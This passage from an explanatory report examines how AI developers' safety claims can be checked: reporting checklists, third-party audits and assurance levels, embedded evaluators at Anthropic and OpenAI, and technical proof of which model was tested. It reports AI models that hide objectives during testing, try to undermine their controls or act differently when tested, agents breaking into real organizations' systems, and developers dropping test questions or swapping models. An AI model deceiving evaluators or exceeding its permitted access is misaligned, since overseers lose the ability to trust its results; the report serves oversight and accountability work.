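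In *U.S. v. Ortiz* and *U.S. v. Johnston*, federal courts excluded DNA results because the samples fell outside limits that the laboratories' own studies had established. In *U.S. v. Lewis*, the court admitted some of the evidence and excluded the rest on similar grounds. The defence would have found exclusion much harder to argue for if the laboratories had not put those limits in writing.

Supporters of checklists can say the same about false statements. The developer of Model M wrote a false figure for the length of its test on the checklist. A leaked log or a former employee could prove the figure false, and a regulator could then punish the developer if the law provides a penalty. It is much harder to punish a company for leaving out something that nobody required it to say.

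This reply works only if somebody discovers the falsehood, and Brundage and colleagues warn that audits in other industries have a weak record of detecting deliberate fraud. They advise auditors either to state which kinds of deception they did not look for or to insist on unusually deep access and strong penalties. The statement must also be specific enough to be false. Maryland's laboratory wrote "as expected" without ever having said what it expected, so nobody could show that it was lying.

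A written answer can also help the person who writes it. Power accepts that auditing is not inherently harmful, and that records can make an organization take account of something it had valued only in principle. For example, the cost of treating a patient was an economist's idea until hospital accounts turned it into a figure managers could use. Similarly, a developer that has to state which score would have delayed a release may discover that nobody had chosen one. It could then choose one before the next test, even if no outsider read the report. Power describes a trade-off between these benefits and the damage that record-keeping can do, so the balance has to be judged case by case.

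### What the critics would accept

None of these critics wants companies to disclose less. Jin and colleagues would keep standards but have them state who must do each task, the minimum they must do and the intermediate steps. They would also involve people other than the standard's users in drafting it, because users tend to want flexibility. In forensics, that could mean asking defence lawyers what error rate they would tolerate.

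In *Outsider Oversight*, Raji, Xu and colleagues (2022) surveyed audit systems in finance, health and environmental regulation, and concluded that audits alone are unlikely to make the makers of algorithms accountable. In their view, outside auditors will have a meaningful role only if governments and others give sustained attention to how the audit system is designed. Brundage and colleagues support audits but also warn against "gameable box-ticking", and they want auditors to combine standard evidence with professional judgment.

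Seth and Sankarapu want a different kind of evidence for the most serious claims. They accept that ordinary tests are adequate for showing that a model has an ability or for measuring bias. But a model that hides an objective during testing can give the same answers as a model without one, so readers could not tell the two apart even from a perfect report of those answers. They propose that outside evaluators also examine the model's internal activity, for example with linear probes, which are simple classifiers trained to detect a particular property in that activity.

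They concede that such methods are not yet mature enough to settle the question. In the meantime, they want lawmakers to limit how much a safety claim can rely on test results. A developer could then publish a complete and truthful report and still be unable to claim, on that evidence, that its model has no hidden objectives.

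## The case for auditors with access to confidential records

Readers of the report on Model M could not have found out about the 60 questions that staff dropped, because the only record of them was in the developer's test logs. Brundage and colleagues think that the public also lacks access to the evidence behind many safety claims. They want outside experts to examine companies' private records and publish conclusions that other people can rely on.

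### Why publication falls short

Companies have good reasons to keep some evidence private. Attackers could exploit a detailed account of a company's security, privacy law protects some training data, and export controls may bar foreign nationals from seeing certain files. Many other records take expertise to interpret. Brundage and colleagues add that readers of a public report can rarely tell whether the company softened or withheld a bad result.

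Businesses already show, under contract, confidential files to financial auditors and prospective buyers. An AI auditor could similarly work in the developer's offices on a monitored laptop, with penalties for leaks. The developer should not be able to watch the auditor's tests, because it could then prepare its next model to pass them. Software that protects both sides' secrets during a test exists, but Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute have tried it only on small systems outside normal use.

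Auditors with wide access can also look beyond the model in the report. AI companies usually run many models, and a correct finding about one can mislead readers about the company. For example, an auditor might confirm that the public version of Model M refuses dangerous requests, while the company's own engineers use a version that doesn't. Or the public product might be secure while the servers that store the weights are not, so a thief could steal the model and run it without safeguards. A checklist for a single test would reveal neither problem. Brundage and colleagues therefore want auditors to examine the whole company, including how it uses its computing power and who decides on a release.

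### How financial auditors check a company's claims

The idea comes largely from financial auditing. A company's managers prepare its accounts, which assert, for example, that the goods in the warehouse exist and that the list of debts is complete. Auditors cannot check every transaction, so they test samples against invoices, bank statements and their own counts, then give an opinion. Limited assurance means that they found no sign of a serious error. Reasonable assurance takes more work and lets them state that the accounts are fair, though neither level is a guarantee.

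A completed checklist commits the developer to specific assertions, such as "the test had 200 questions", which an auditor can check against the logs, much as a financial auditor checks a company's accounts against its records. STREAM already allows this kind of check, through third-party attestations, for details that are too sensitive to publish, but an audit would also test the published statements.

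To find questions dropped from Model M's report, the auditor has to pick a sample from the 260 questions in the logs and look for each one in the report. A random sample of ten will include at least one of the 60 missing questions about 93% of the time. Picking ten of the report's 200 questions and looking them up in the logs would show only that the reported questions are real. Sampling is much better at finding widespread faults than rare ones. If the only fault were three wrongly marked answers among the 260, a random sample of ten would include at least one of them only about 11% of the time. Sampling also won't reveal the 60 dropped questions if the developer has deleted them from the logs.

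An auditor who tests only the listed assertions will miss whatever the checklist leaves out, such as the novices' unaided score in Model M's case. For this reason, Brundage and colleagues want auditors to choose their own measures and criteria, and to widen the audit if they find something unexpected.

### Four levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues divide audits into four AI Assurance Levels (AALs). Each level in the table includes the access given at the levels below it. The costs are their own estimates, which they describe as very uncertain.

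| Level | Duration | What the auditor sees | What the auditor takes on trust | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | Answers from several versions of the model, with some safeguards switched off on request; a few internal documents | Most of what the company states about its training and practices | $300,000–$600,000 |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least | Some of the model's internals; samples of training and test logs; records of decisions and computing use; staff in several departments | That the samples are representative and the company is not actively deceiving the auditor | $1 million or more |
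| AAL-3, high | Several years | All models and training data; any system or decision; internal messages about safety | That the monitoring works and at least one auditor is honest and competent | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident records; sites and staff at short notice; hardware | That nobody has found a completely new way to cheat or an unknown flaw in well-studied cryptography | Several million dollars a year |

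At AAL-1, an auditor could discover that Model M has a dangerous ability, if standard tests bring it out, or that an advertised safeguard doesn't work. The auditor would probably miss the dropped questions, because most of the information about the company's own tests comes from written statements by staff. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that some industries would not call such a brief check an audit.

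AAL-2 is the lowest level at which an auditor would probably discover the dropped questions. The auditor reads samples of the logs, repeats some of the company's tests and asks staff how they make decisions in practice. These checks can reveal carelessness and the selective use of good results. The auditor also confirms that the deployed model is the one the company tested, but could still miss a secret training run or a well-planned fraud.

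At AAL-3, the auditor may examine anything and follows major decisions as they happen, and someone other than the company must fund the audit. Brundage and colleagues expect such an audit to catch most concealment, but they accept that people who think the company would cheat at every opportunity would still not rely on it when the stakes are very high.

AAL-4 is meant to satisfy even those people. Several independent teams would make unannounced inspections, offer rewards to whistleblowers and use hardware to prove which software had run. Brundage and colleagues suggest using it, for example, to check whether the United States and China are both keeping an AI safety agreement.

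For now they recommend AAL-1 for every company whose best system is within about a year of the state of the art, and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leaders. In January 2026 they expected AAL-2 to become practical by mid-year. They thought AAL-3 might be ready in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027, but only with large investments. The audits they recommend today can therefore find honest mistakes and sloppy work but are much less likely to find deliberate deception.

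### What reviewers with access have found

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, has reviewed several of Anthropic's risk assessments. In February 2026 Anthropic judged the risk of catastrophe from its models automating research to be very low. Its tests of how well the models worked alone had become too easy to show whether this was true. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* explains that the conclusion rested mainly on a survey of 16 Anthropic staff.

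METR (2026) wrote that it would probably have disagreed with Anthropic's conclusion on the original evidence alone. It accepted the conclusion because of later evidence, including its own tests of the model, Claude Opus 4.6. A checklist entry reading "we surveyed 16 staff" would have been complete and true, but it took a reviewer to judge that the survey was too little to support the claim. Some of METR's evidence was public, so the review shows the value of expertise at least as clearly as the value of access.

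Access mattered more in a review of whether the same model might sabotage its users' work. Anthropic gave METR the unredacted version of its report, and METR's published review (2026) discusses what Anthropic removed from the public version, so readers had an outside opinion on material they could not see.

METR has also assessed several companies at once. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), each company shared its most capable internal model, including the reasoning the model writes before it answers, and private information about how staff used and monitored AI. METR wrote a private report for each company, and the companies then decided which of their confidential information could appear in the public report.

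### Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

In the autumn of 2026, outside evaluators began moving into AI companies' offices. Interest in outside evaluation had grown since July, when OpenAI's AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Anthropic pledged to give outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, made a similar promise in September.

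Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) that six METR staff now had employee-like access. Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators see less and have more limited rights to publish. Anthropic compared the METR team to resident bank examiners, the government supervisors who work inside large banks. The METR team has similar daily contact with the company, but bank examiners get their powers from the law, whereas METR is there at Anthropic's invitation.

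OpenAI followed on November 16 with four agreements, announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. All four evaluators may publish, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays. Its principles for outside assessors already included time to fix problems before publication (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*). A delay makes sense for a security flaw that attackers could exploit. For other findings, it gives the company time to change the system before readers learn what was wrong.

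Apollo Research, which studies whether AI models deceive people, has six staff at OpenAI for four months. Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says their task is to find out whether models try to undermine their own controls, and whether OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind such attempts. The staff can use relevant code, data and training records and can question unfinished versions of models. According to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, OpenAI may withhold information for technical, security or intellectual property reasons, but may not withhold it merely because it is unfavourable.

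The same principle applies to redactions, although they can cover the evidence behind a conclusion. Apollo may explain how a redaction affects its findings. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by thezvi, quotes a further restriction on interviews. Apollo can't publish what an employee tells it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it some other way. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo can report the refusal.

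METR's first task at OpenAI is to look for misaligned behaviour in the company's largest reinforcement learning run, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. METR can sample saved versions of the model, transcripts and monitoring records, and it sets its own priorities within that run. OpenAI acknowledges that this is narrower than the survey METR had proposed. The two have agreed in principle on another assessment, of OpenAI's monitoring systems, but not on its scope.

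Transluce, a nonprofit research laboratory, will spend six weeks assessing whether OpenAI's own tests detect deception and similar behaviour. *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes the terms in unusual detail. The team can use a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI has not released, and read transcripts and safety documents. It can request more access, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's, and it will publish a list of what it requested and what OpenAI refused.

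Transluce may not publish any results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. The safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the full report, and Transluce can take disputes over access or redactions to the committee. Transluce accepts no payment, but OpenAI covers computing costs and provides equipment and desks. According to a summary by Stan Ventures, OpenAI compensated earlier outside assessors with money or subsidized computing and said the amount never depended on the results.

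The fourth evaluator, Goodfire, studies the internal workings of AI models and will help OpenAI monitor and debug its training runs. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that Goodfire will publish some of its findings, but that they are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. Thezvi thinks this looks much like contract work. It may well make the models safer, but it is closer to consulting than to an audit.

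Critics thought OpenAI had fallen well short of Altman's promise. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, said in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four evaluators seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards for such arrangements exist yet, that evaluators can ask to speak to more people, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

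The arrangements do not fit neatly into the four assurance levels. Apollo had four months and access to training records, which resembles AAL-2. But an AAL-2 auditor might also confirm that the company followed its own rules before a release, and thezvi points out that none of the four evaluators has the job of checking whether OpenAI keeps its safety commitments.

### The dismissal of three OpenAI researchers

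Interviews help auditors only if staff feel free to speak. On October 9, OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". The Associated Press reported both sides in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (October 2026). OpenAI said an investigation had found that they broke its policies on handling sensitive information, and denied firing them for raising safety concerns or speaking out.

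The researchers dispute this and accuse the company of putting its own interests before safety. NPR reported that Korbak had been OpenAI's technical contact for two of the outside evaluators who investigated the Hugging Face attack. Korbak recalled being told that the problem was how Korbak had communicated with METR, and replied that talking to METR was the job. In a joint letter, the three said they feared that how OpenAI communicated about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety.

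Outsiders cannot tell which account is right without knowing what information the researchers shared. Either way, the dismissals could make auditing harder, because employees who are unsure what they may tell an evaluator have good reason to say less. Apollo's terms may add to their caution. If an employee who is not on OpenAI's approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation.

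### Dependence on the audited company

An auditor who needs a company's permission may hesitate to offend it. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objects that OpenAI can approve the members of some evaluation teams and choose which staff they interview. The magazine is not a neutral observer, because its parent organization has sued OpenAI. But Transluce confirms that OpenAI had to approve its team. OpenAI can screen team members for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest.

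Evaluators that refuse payment from a developer can still have other ties to it. Transluce hopes to return in early 2027 for a longer assessment with broader access, which OpenAI could decline to grant. Apollo has worked with OpenAI on research into preventing models from scheming, and will now examine related behaviour in OpenAI's models. OpenAI reportedly considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion. A financial auditor with similar ties would face hard questions about its independence, although these ties do not show that any evaluator's findings will be biased.

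Brundage and colleagues propose several safeguards. Auditors would disclose their financial ties and wait before moving between audit work and industry jobs. Standard contracts would make it harder for companies to shop around for a lenient auditor. A national body would inspect the auditors themselves, as a US body does for auditors of public companies. If a company refused access without a good reason, the auditor would draw an unfavourable conclusion, as financial auditing standards allow.

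The autumn agreements include a weaker version of this last safeguard. They allow Apollo and Transluce to report that OpenAI withheld something and to explain how this limits their conclusions. Readers then know that evidence is missing, but they can't tell whether it was harmless.

### Too few auditors and no common standard

METR carried out the Anthropic reviews, wrote the report on several companies and now works inside both Anthropic and OpenAI. This heavy reliance on one organization suggests that few others are available. The investigation of the Hugging Face attack was also short of experts. According to Mother Jones, three researchers had six days on site and far more material than they could read, so they gave much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgment they considered significantly worse than a human's.

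Brundage and colleagues accept that the field must grow quickly without lowering its standards. They suggest accrediting auditors, letting a lead auditor hire specialists in subjects such as biosafety, and automating routine checks. Several of the paper's contributors work at METR, Apollo and Transluce, which could gain from a larger market for audits, but they have more experience of this work than almost anyone else.

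The lack of an agreed standard may be harder to fix. Accounting rules specify when a sale counts as revenue, but no comparable rules specify how much elicitation is enough in an AI audit. Transluce will describe its working conditions using a standard called AEF-1, which covers matters such as access and independence but does not define an acceptable level of risk. Brundage and colleagues propose that auditors compare a company's practices with its own safety policies, the law and industry best practice. Auditors could do this now, but a company with modest policies would find them easy to meet.

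What auditors examine also matters. *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026), from the Center for Democracy and Technology, an advocacy group, warns that a badly designed system of outside assessment could overlook the most consequential sources of risk and the harms that most affect people, and could even "do more to protect AI companies than people". OpenAI's first agreements focus on misaligned behaviour during training and internal use. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to cover harms to ordinary users too, such as addiction to AI or encouragement of self-harm. A favourable report from all four of OpenAI's evaluators could be accurate without covering these harms.

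## The case for technical proof of which system was tested

An auditor who works inside a company can look up which version of a model was tested and which version customers now use, but everyone else has to trust the auditor. Supporters of technical proof want evidence that outsiders can check, such as a record signed by a computer chip. They can point to several recent cases where the system in use, or the conditions of a test, did not match the description.

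### A leaderboard score for a different model

LMArena, a public leaderboard, ranks models by popular vote. Visitors ask a question, see answers from two unnamed models and pick the better one. When Meta released the weights of Llama 4 Maverick on April 5, 2025, it advertised an LMArena score of 1417. Meta's *The Llama 4 herd* (2025) attributes the score to an "experimental chat version", which was not the version people could download.

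Within days, LMArena said Meta should have made clear that it had customized the experimental model to please human voters, and announced a change to its rules (statement reposted by Willison, 2025). The Decoder (2025) reported that the experimental model gave longer answers with more formatting and frequent emoticons. The standard version of Maverick later ranked 32nd.

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) reports that Meta also tested 27 private variants on the leaderboard in March 2025 alone. According to The Decoder, Yann LeCun, Meta's departing chief AI scientist, later told the Financial Times that the team had used different models for different benchmarks and that the results "were fudged a little bit".

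Meta said the tested version was experimental, so it might have earned some credit for a checklist item on the model version. But readers couldn't tell from that label how the tested version differed from the one they could download.

### Services that may run something else

Many customers use a model through an endpoint, an internet address that receives a question and returns the model's answer. They can't see which weights produced the answer. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) compared 31 commercial endpoints for four Llama models with the weights Meta had published. Answers from 11 endpoints were detectably different from those produced by Meta's weights. Some endpoints' answers differed more than those of an entirely different model would have. The providers may have compressed the model to save money or set it up wrongly, but the comparison could not show which.

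Unofficial resellers are a more serious problem. In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) identified 17 that claim to offer models such as GPT-5 in countries where the official service is unavailable, and found their addresses in 187 research papers. They tested 24 endpoints from three of these resellers, and 11 failed an identity check. Gemini 2.5 Flash answered about 84% of medical test questions correctly through Google's own service, but only about 37% through the resellers.

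A researcher who used one of these services could honestly fill in the checklist item on the model version and still name the wrong model. However, this evidence concerns companies that run or resell other companies' models, and does not show that leading developers swap models on their own services.

### A test condition that was false

In July 2026, Anthropic discovered that it had been wrong about the conditions under which some of its tests ran. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes exercises in which a model had to break into a fictional company's computers and find a hidden piece of information. The prompts said that the exercise was a simulation with no internet access, but a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the firm that had built the tests, had left the machines connected. In three incidents, models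 broke into the systems of real organizations.

Neither company knew about the connection until Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs. That review was incomplete, and in August, while assembling records for METR, Anthropic found more runs with internet access, including a fourth incident, from January. It then scanned about 481 million records and found no other cases as serious.

A model report that said "the model had no internet access" would have been false, although the staff believed it. An auditor who checked the statement against the prompts in the logs would have wrongly confirmed it. To find the error, the auditor would have had to examine the network or look for signs of internet traffic.

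### Identifying the weights with a hash

The easiest remedy for uncertainty about which version was tested is a cryptographic hash, a short string of characters that software computes from a file. The same file always gives the same hash, and changing even one digit gives a completely different one. If the hashing method is sound, nobody can feasibly construct two files with the same hash.

The developer of Model M could compute the hash of the weights before the test and print it in the report. An auditor who later gained access to the deployed weights would hash them and compare the results. If the hashes matched, the files would be identical. The developer would not have to publish the weights, because nobody can work backwards from the hash to the file. For Llama 4, anyone could have made this comparison, since the released weights could be downloaded.

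A hash of the weights identifies only the weights. Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 would have the same hash despite their different safeguards, so a developer would also need to record hashes of the safeguards, the standing instructions and the software that runs the model. A hash printed in a report also does not prove that those weights were the ones tested.

Audrey Tang, who helped set up Taiwan's AI Evaluation Center in 2023, wants to apply a similar idea to the whole testing process. *Safety Cases We Can Check Together* (Tang, 2026) proposes tests that the public can replay. Even when the auditors' software is open to inspection, outsiders cannot confirm that the auditors examined the system the public uses or that the published transcript is complete.

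Tang bases the idea on the "reproducible build", which is now normal for operating systems, including proprietary ones. Each component has a hash, and someone who builds the program again from the same source code should get an identical file. The comparison suits the software used for testing better than the weights of a large model, because few outsiders could afford to repeat the training even if they had the data. Replay also has to protect confidential material. Tang was helping SpaceXAI to publish its "For You" recommendation engine, and thought that releasing the running weights could help fraudsters without establishing which system the company had released.

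### A record signed by secure hardware

Secure hardware can link a hash to a test result. Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, built a prototype around an enclave, a protected area of a computer that even the machine's owner should be unable to read or alter. Their procedure works as follows:

1. The auditor and a regulator agree on the test's code and questions.
2. The enclave starts up from published software. The hardware signs a record of that software, and the developer and auditor check the signature.
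3. The developer sends in the encrypted weights, and the auditor sends in the encrypted test. Neither can read the other's files.
4. The enclave computes hashes of the weights, the code and the questions, then runs the test and produces a single score.
5. The hardware signs a record that ties the hashes to the score, and the enclave publishes the record in a public log.
6. Customers later use the model through another enclave, which shuts down if the hash of its weights does not match the log. Each answer comes with its own signed record.

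This would have prevented two of the problems with Model M. Staff could not have dropped 60 questions after seeing the answers, because the auditor would have supplied all 260 and the signed record would have covered them. The developer also could not have quietly replaced the March snapshot with a later version, because the customers' enclave would have rejected the later version.

The prototype used Llama 3.1 8B, a small model with 8 billion weights, which Schnabl and colleagues compressed to fit into the enclave's memory. They ran it on 500 questions from each of three standard tests. The table compares its speed, cost and accuracy with those of two ordinary setups. A token is a word or part of a word. The accuracy figures come from MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge.

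| Setup | Tokens per second | Cost of 100,000 tokens | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enclave, compressed model | 1.84 | $5.80 | 51.4% |
| Ordinary processor, compressed model | 2.04 | $2.61 | 52.6% |
| Graphics chip (GPU), uncompressed model | 202 | $0.12 | 58.9% |

The enclave therefore cost about 48 times as much as the GPU. Schnabl and colleagues report a ratio of 21.7, but by their prices that is the ratio for an ordinary processor without an enclave. A short test may be affordable even at the higher ratio. If Model M were this small and wrote 1,000 tokens for each of 200 questions, the test would cost about $12 and take about 30 hours in the enclave, compared with 24 cents and 17 minutes on the GPU.

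Model size is a harder problem. Schnabl and colleagues expect the extra cost to fall to about five times with GPUs that have a secure mode, such as Nvidia's H100. But they wrote in June 2025 that this mode did not work across several GPUs, and the largest models do not fit on one. Their procedure lets a developer test a compressed copy and deploy the full model, with a signed record that the copy was made from that model. This brings back some of the original uncertainty, because the two versions can perform differently. In the prototype, the compressed model scored 7.5 percentage points lower than the full one, although the two setups also allowed different amounts of text.

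Users must also trust the hardware's maker, in this case Amazon. Researchers have repeatedly found ways to attack secure hardware. Running the same test on several makers' hardware would help people who distrust one of them, but it would also give thieves more targets, because a single broken enclave could leak the weights.

### Proof without trusting a chip

A zero-knowledge proof, which shows mathematically that a statement is true without revealing anything else, could remove the need to trust a hardware maker. The developer first publishes a commitment to the weights, a hash-like string that ties the developer to one particular file. It then runs the model on the agreed questions, and software turns the calculation into a proof that the committed weights produced the reported score. Anyone can check the proof without seeing the weights, and a developer that had used different weights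 could not feasibly produce a valid one.

The proof is hard to produce because it has to cover every step of the model's arithmetic, and a large model performs billions of operations for each token. Schnabl and colleagues describe a 2024 system of this kind as orders of magnitude slower than their own, which was about a hundred times slower than a GPU. At those speeds, a developer might prove a few answers from a small model, but not a long test of a large one.

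### Comparing answers statistically

An outsider who has no help from the provider can still compare answers. Gao and colleagues send the same prompts to the endpoint and to a trusted copy of the model, collect several answers from each and count the positions at which two answers have the same token. They then calculate:

difference = (average match between two trusted answers) + (average match between two endpoint answers) − 2 × (average match between a trusted answer and an endpoint answer)

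Suppose two answers from the same source match at 20 positions on average. If answers from different sources also match at 20, the difference is 20 + 20 − 40 = 0, as expected for identical models. If they match at only 14, the difference is 20 + 20 − 28 = 12. To judge whether chance could explain this, the auditor can pool the answers, randomly split them into two new sets many times, and recalculate the difference each time. The test flags the endpoint if fewer than 5% of these splits give a difference at least as large as the real one.

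With about ten answers to each of 25 prompts, this method typically had a 77% chance of detecting that someone had compressed a model or added a hidden watermark to its text. Each audit of a commercial endpoint cost less than $1.

Honest providers can fail such a test, though, because many add their own standing instructions to each question. *AgentProv* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) found that these instructions caused Gao and colleagues' test to wrongly flag honest endpoints 67% of the time. The paper's alternative test looks at which tool a model chooses when several would do, such as Gmail, Outlook or Yahoo for sending an email. These choices are stable, and added instructions seldom change them. The tool test distinguished all 630 pairs of 36 downloadable models. Under added instructions, it wrongly flagged honest endpoints 7% of the time, although that figure comes from only five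 small models.

A provider might also swap the model for only some requests. *API-TAIL* (2026), from TokenRhythm Technologies, describes a test for this. The auditor calculates how improbable each answer would be if the advertised model had written it, adjusts for settings that affect all the answers, and counts the answers that are still extremely improbable. The endpoint fails the test if it produces more of these than any of a range of honest setups normally would.

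The experiments used models with 27 billion and 31 billion weights. When a provider replaced 10% of the answers, 200 requests gave at least a 69% chance of detection in 13 of 16 settings, for less than $0.16 in fees. Adapted versions of two older tests, including Gao and colleagues', detected nothing in the settings where the company compared them. But under typical user settings, the new test never detected the substitution when one deployment of the advertised model's previous release supplied 10% of the answers, even with 400 requests. This failure is serious because an older release is an obvious choice for a provider that wants to cut costs.

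This method needs the advertised model's weights, which outsiders don't have for a proprietary model. Wang and colleagues' test can instead use the developer's official service as the reference when checking a reseller, but that doesn't help an auditor check the official service itself. For Model M, the auditor could save answers during the original test and compare them with new ones later. The developer should not know which questions the auditor will use, or it could send only those to the tested version. For a similar reason, Zhang and colleagues did not contact the resellers during their study.

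Even a successful comparison is weaker evidence than a signed record. Zhang and colleagues say that a match with a known model is evidence of a system's identity but not proof, and that an endpoint that passes once may run something else later.

### What a valid proof can miss

If Anthropic had run its cybersecurity tests on secure hardware, signed records could have shown which weights ran and which prompt they received. But the prompt would still have contained the false statement about internet access. Signed records cover only what their designers chose to measure, and the fault was in how other machines were connected. The designers could include the network settings, but only if they thought of them beforehand. Anthropic says that checking every possible route to the internet before the tests and monitoring the logs live would have helped reveal the fault sooner. An auditor could also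 have tried to open an outside website from the test machine.

Technical proof also cannot show that the developer chose a suitable test. Meta's experimental model did score 1417, so a signed record would have confirmed the score. The record's hash would have shown that the downloadable model was different, but not whether voters' preferences were a good measure of quality. Proof that Model M scored 40% would not show that experts were the right comparison, or that the model behaves the same way when it does not recognize a test. A developer could also obtain signed records for 27 variants and advertise only the best, unless the public log included every run.

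Updates cause a different problem, because any change to the weights changes the hash. A minor repair and a month of training on scientific papers would both produce a mismatch, and no one could tell from the hash which change mattered. The developer would have to repeat the test or explain why the old result still applied. Brundage and colleagues want audit findings to state the assumptions they depend on and to expire automatically when those no longer hold.

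Statistical comparison can help detect such changes. Gao and colleagues trained a small Llama model on 1,000 examples of computer code and compared its continuations of Wikipedia passages with the original model's. After one pass through the examples, their test had a better than even chance of detecting the change. An auditor of Model M might therefore notice the extra month of training without asking the model any questions about laboratory work. But the auditor would have to repeat the laboratory test to find out whether the model had become more dangerous.

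## Whether checklists produce complete and true answers

Most readers of a model report have only the report and perhaps a completed checklist, not the developer's logs or a record signed by secure hardware. The checklist's value depends on whether it makes authors report more than they otherwise would and whether what they report is true. Medical researchers have examined thousands of papers, mostly to answer the first question. There is less evidence on the second, but in some studies outsiders compared authors' answers with the papers themselves or with older public records.

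### Journals that endorse CONSORT

CONSORT, first published in 1996, is the standard reporting checklist for randomized clinical trials. Its items include how authors decided on the number of patients, how they generated the random order of treatments, and who knew which treatment each patient was getting. More than 600 journals had endorsed it by 2012.

Turner, Shamseer and colleagues (2012), in *Does use of the CONSORT Statement impact the completeness of reporting*, summarize a review of CONSORT's effects for Cochrane, which publishes systematic reviews of medical evidence. They found 50 evaluations covering 16,604 trials. They mainly compared journals that endorsed CONSORT with journals that did not, on 27 measures of completeness. The endorsing journals did better on 25, but only five of the differences were statistically significant at the strict 1% level the team had chosen.

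One of the five concerned allocation concealment, which prevents the staff who enrol patients from knowing which treatment the next patient will get. Trials in endorsing journals were 81% more likely to describe it adequately and 61% more likely to explain the sample size. Readers need these details to judge whether a trial was fair.

The review cannot show that CONSORT caused the difference. None of the 50 evaluations was a randomized experiment, and the journals that chose to endorse the checklist may already have had more careful editors. A journal could count as endorsing the checklist just by recommending it in its instructions to authors. Turner and colleagues could not establish which journals checked whether authors had followed it, so they measured the effect of endorsement more than the effect of using the checklist. Four of the five people who wrote the summary disclose that they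 led CONSORT or worked for it.

Even with this support, many trial reports remained incomplete. *Poor reporting quality of randomized controlled trials comparing treatments of COVID-19* examined 127 publications from the first year of the pandemic. On average they met 52.4% of the checklist, and the worst met less than 9%. Only four adequately described how staff had carried out the randomization. These reports may be worse than usual because researchers were writing in an emergency, but CONSORT was more than 20 years old by then.

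### A request at PLOS ONE

An experiment can separate the effect of a checklist from the effect of a good journal. In *A randomised controlled trial of an Intervention to Improve Compliance*, Hair, Macleod and colleagues (2019) tested ARRIVE, a checklist for animal research, at the large open-access journal PLOS ONE. They randomly divided 1,689 manuscripts submitted in 2015 into two groups. Authors in one group received an email saying that they had to complete the checklist, giving a page number for each item, before their manuscript could go forward. The journal handled the other group as usual. Neither the authors nor the peer reviewers knew about the experiment.

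The journal accepted 672 of the manuscripts, 332 from the checklist group and 340 from the other. (The paper's abstract gives the total as 762, but the groups add up to 672.) Trained assessors then checked each accepted paper against ARRIVE's 38 parts, without knowing which group it came from.

No paper in either group met every part. The median paper met 39.5% of the relevant parts if the journal had asked for a checklist and 36.8% if it had not. Only one of the 38 parts, the description of how the animals were kept (including their food and lighting), improved significantly, from 52% of papers to 74%. Authors may have added these facts because laboratories have them to hand and lose nothing by giving them.

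No paper succeeded on all 38 parts, but that is a very demanding target, so the small change in the median is more informative. The checklist request also had little effect on the most important items. Research funders and journals had singled out four facts that readers need about an animal experiment: whether the researchers assigned animals to groups at random, whether the people measuring the results knew which group an animal was in, how the researchers chose the number of animals, and whether they left any out of the analysis. Among the papers with a checklist request, 0.9% reported all four, compared with 1.5% of the others. More authors in the checklist group mentioned random assignment (42% against 29%), but Hair and colleagues did not test whether chance could explain that difference.

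The email described the checklist as compulsory, but if authors didn't send one, staff asked once more and then let the manuscript proceed. Of the 332 accepted papers, 31 never had a checklist. More importantly, nobody compared the completed checklists with the manuscripts, so an author could write "page 6" beside the item on sample size because page 6 gave the number of animals, even if it did not explain how the researchers had chosen that number.

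The experiment shows that asking for a checklist without reading it achieves very little. The request also took authors and staff some time, since the typical manuscript spent nine days in the editorial office instead of six.

### A requirement at the Nature journals

Nature and its sister journals took a firmer approach from May 2013, requiring researchers to complete a checklist when revising life science papers. *Did a change in Nature journals' editorial policy for life sciences research* (2019), from the same Edinburgh research centre as the PLOS ONE experiment, compared papers submitted before and after the change, using the same four facts about animal experiments.

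Before the change at the Nature journals, none of 203 papers on animal experiments reported all four facts that applied to them. Afterwards, 31 of 189 (16.4%) did. (The abstract gives the total after the change as 181, but the results and tables give 189, which fits the percentage.) Among similar papers from other publishers, 1 of 164 did before and 1 of 189 after, so the improvement at the Nature journals is unlikely to reflect a general trend in the field.

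It is less certain that the checklist itself caused the improvement, because the study was not a randomized experiment. The journals' editors and reviewers may have started paying more attention to reporting at the same time. This hardly weakens the result for someone designing a reporting system, because that attention may be what makes a checklist work. But adopting the checklist without that attention might fail, as it did at PLOS ONE.

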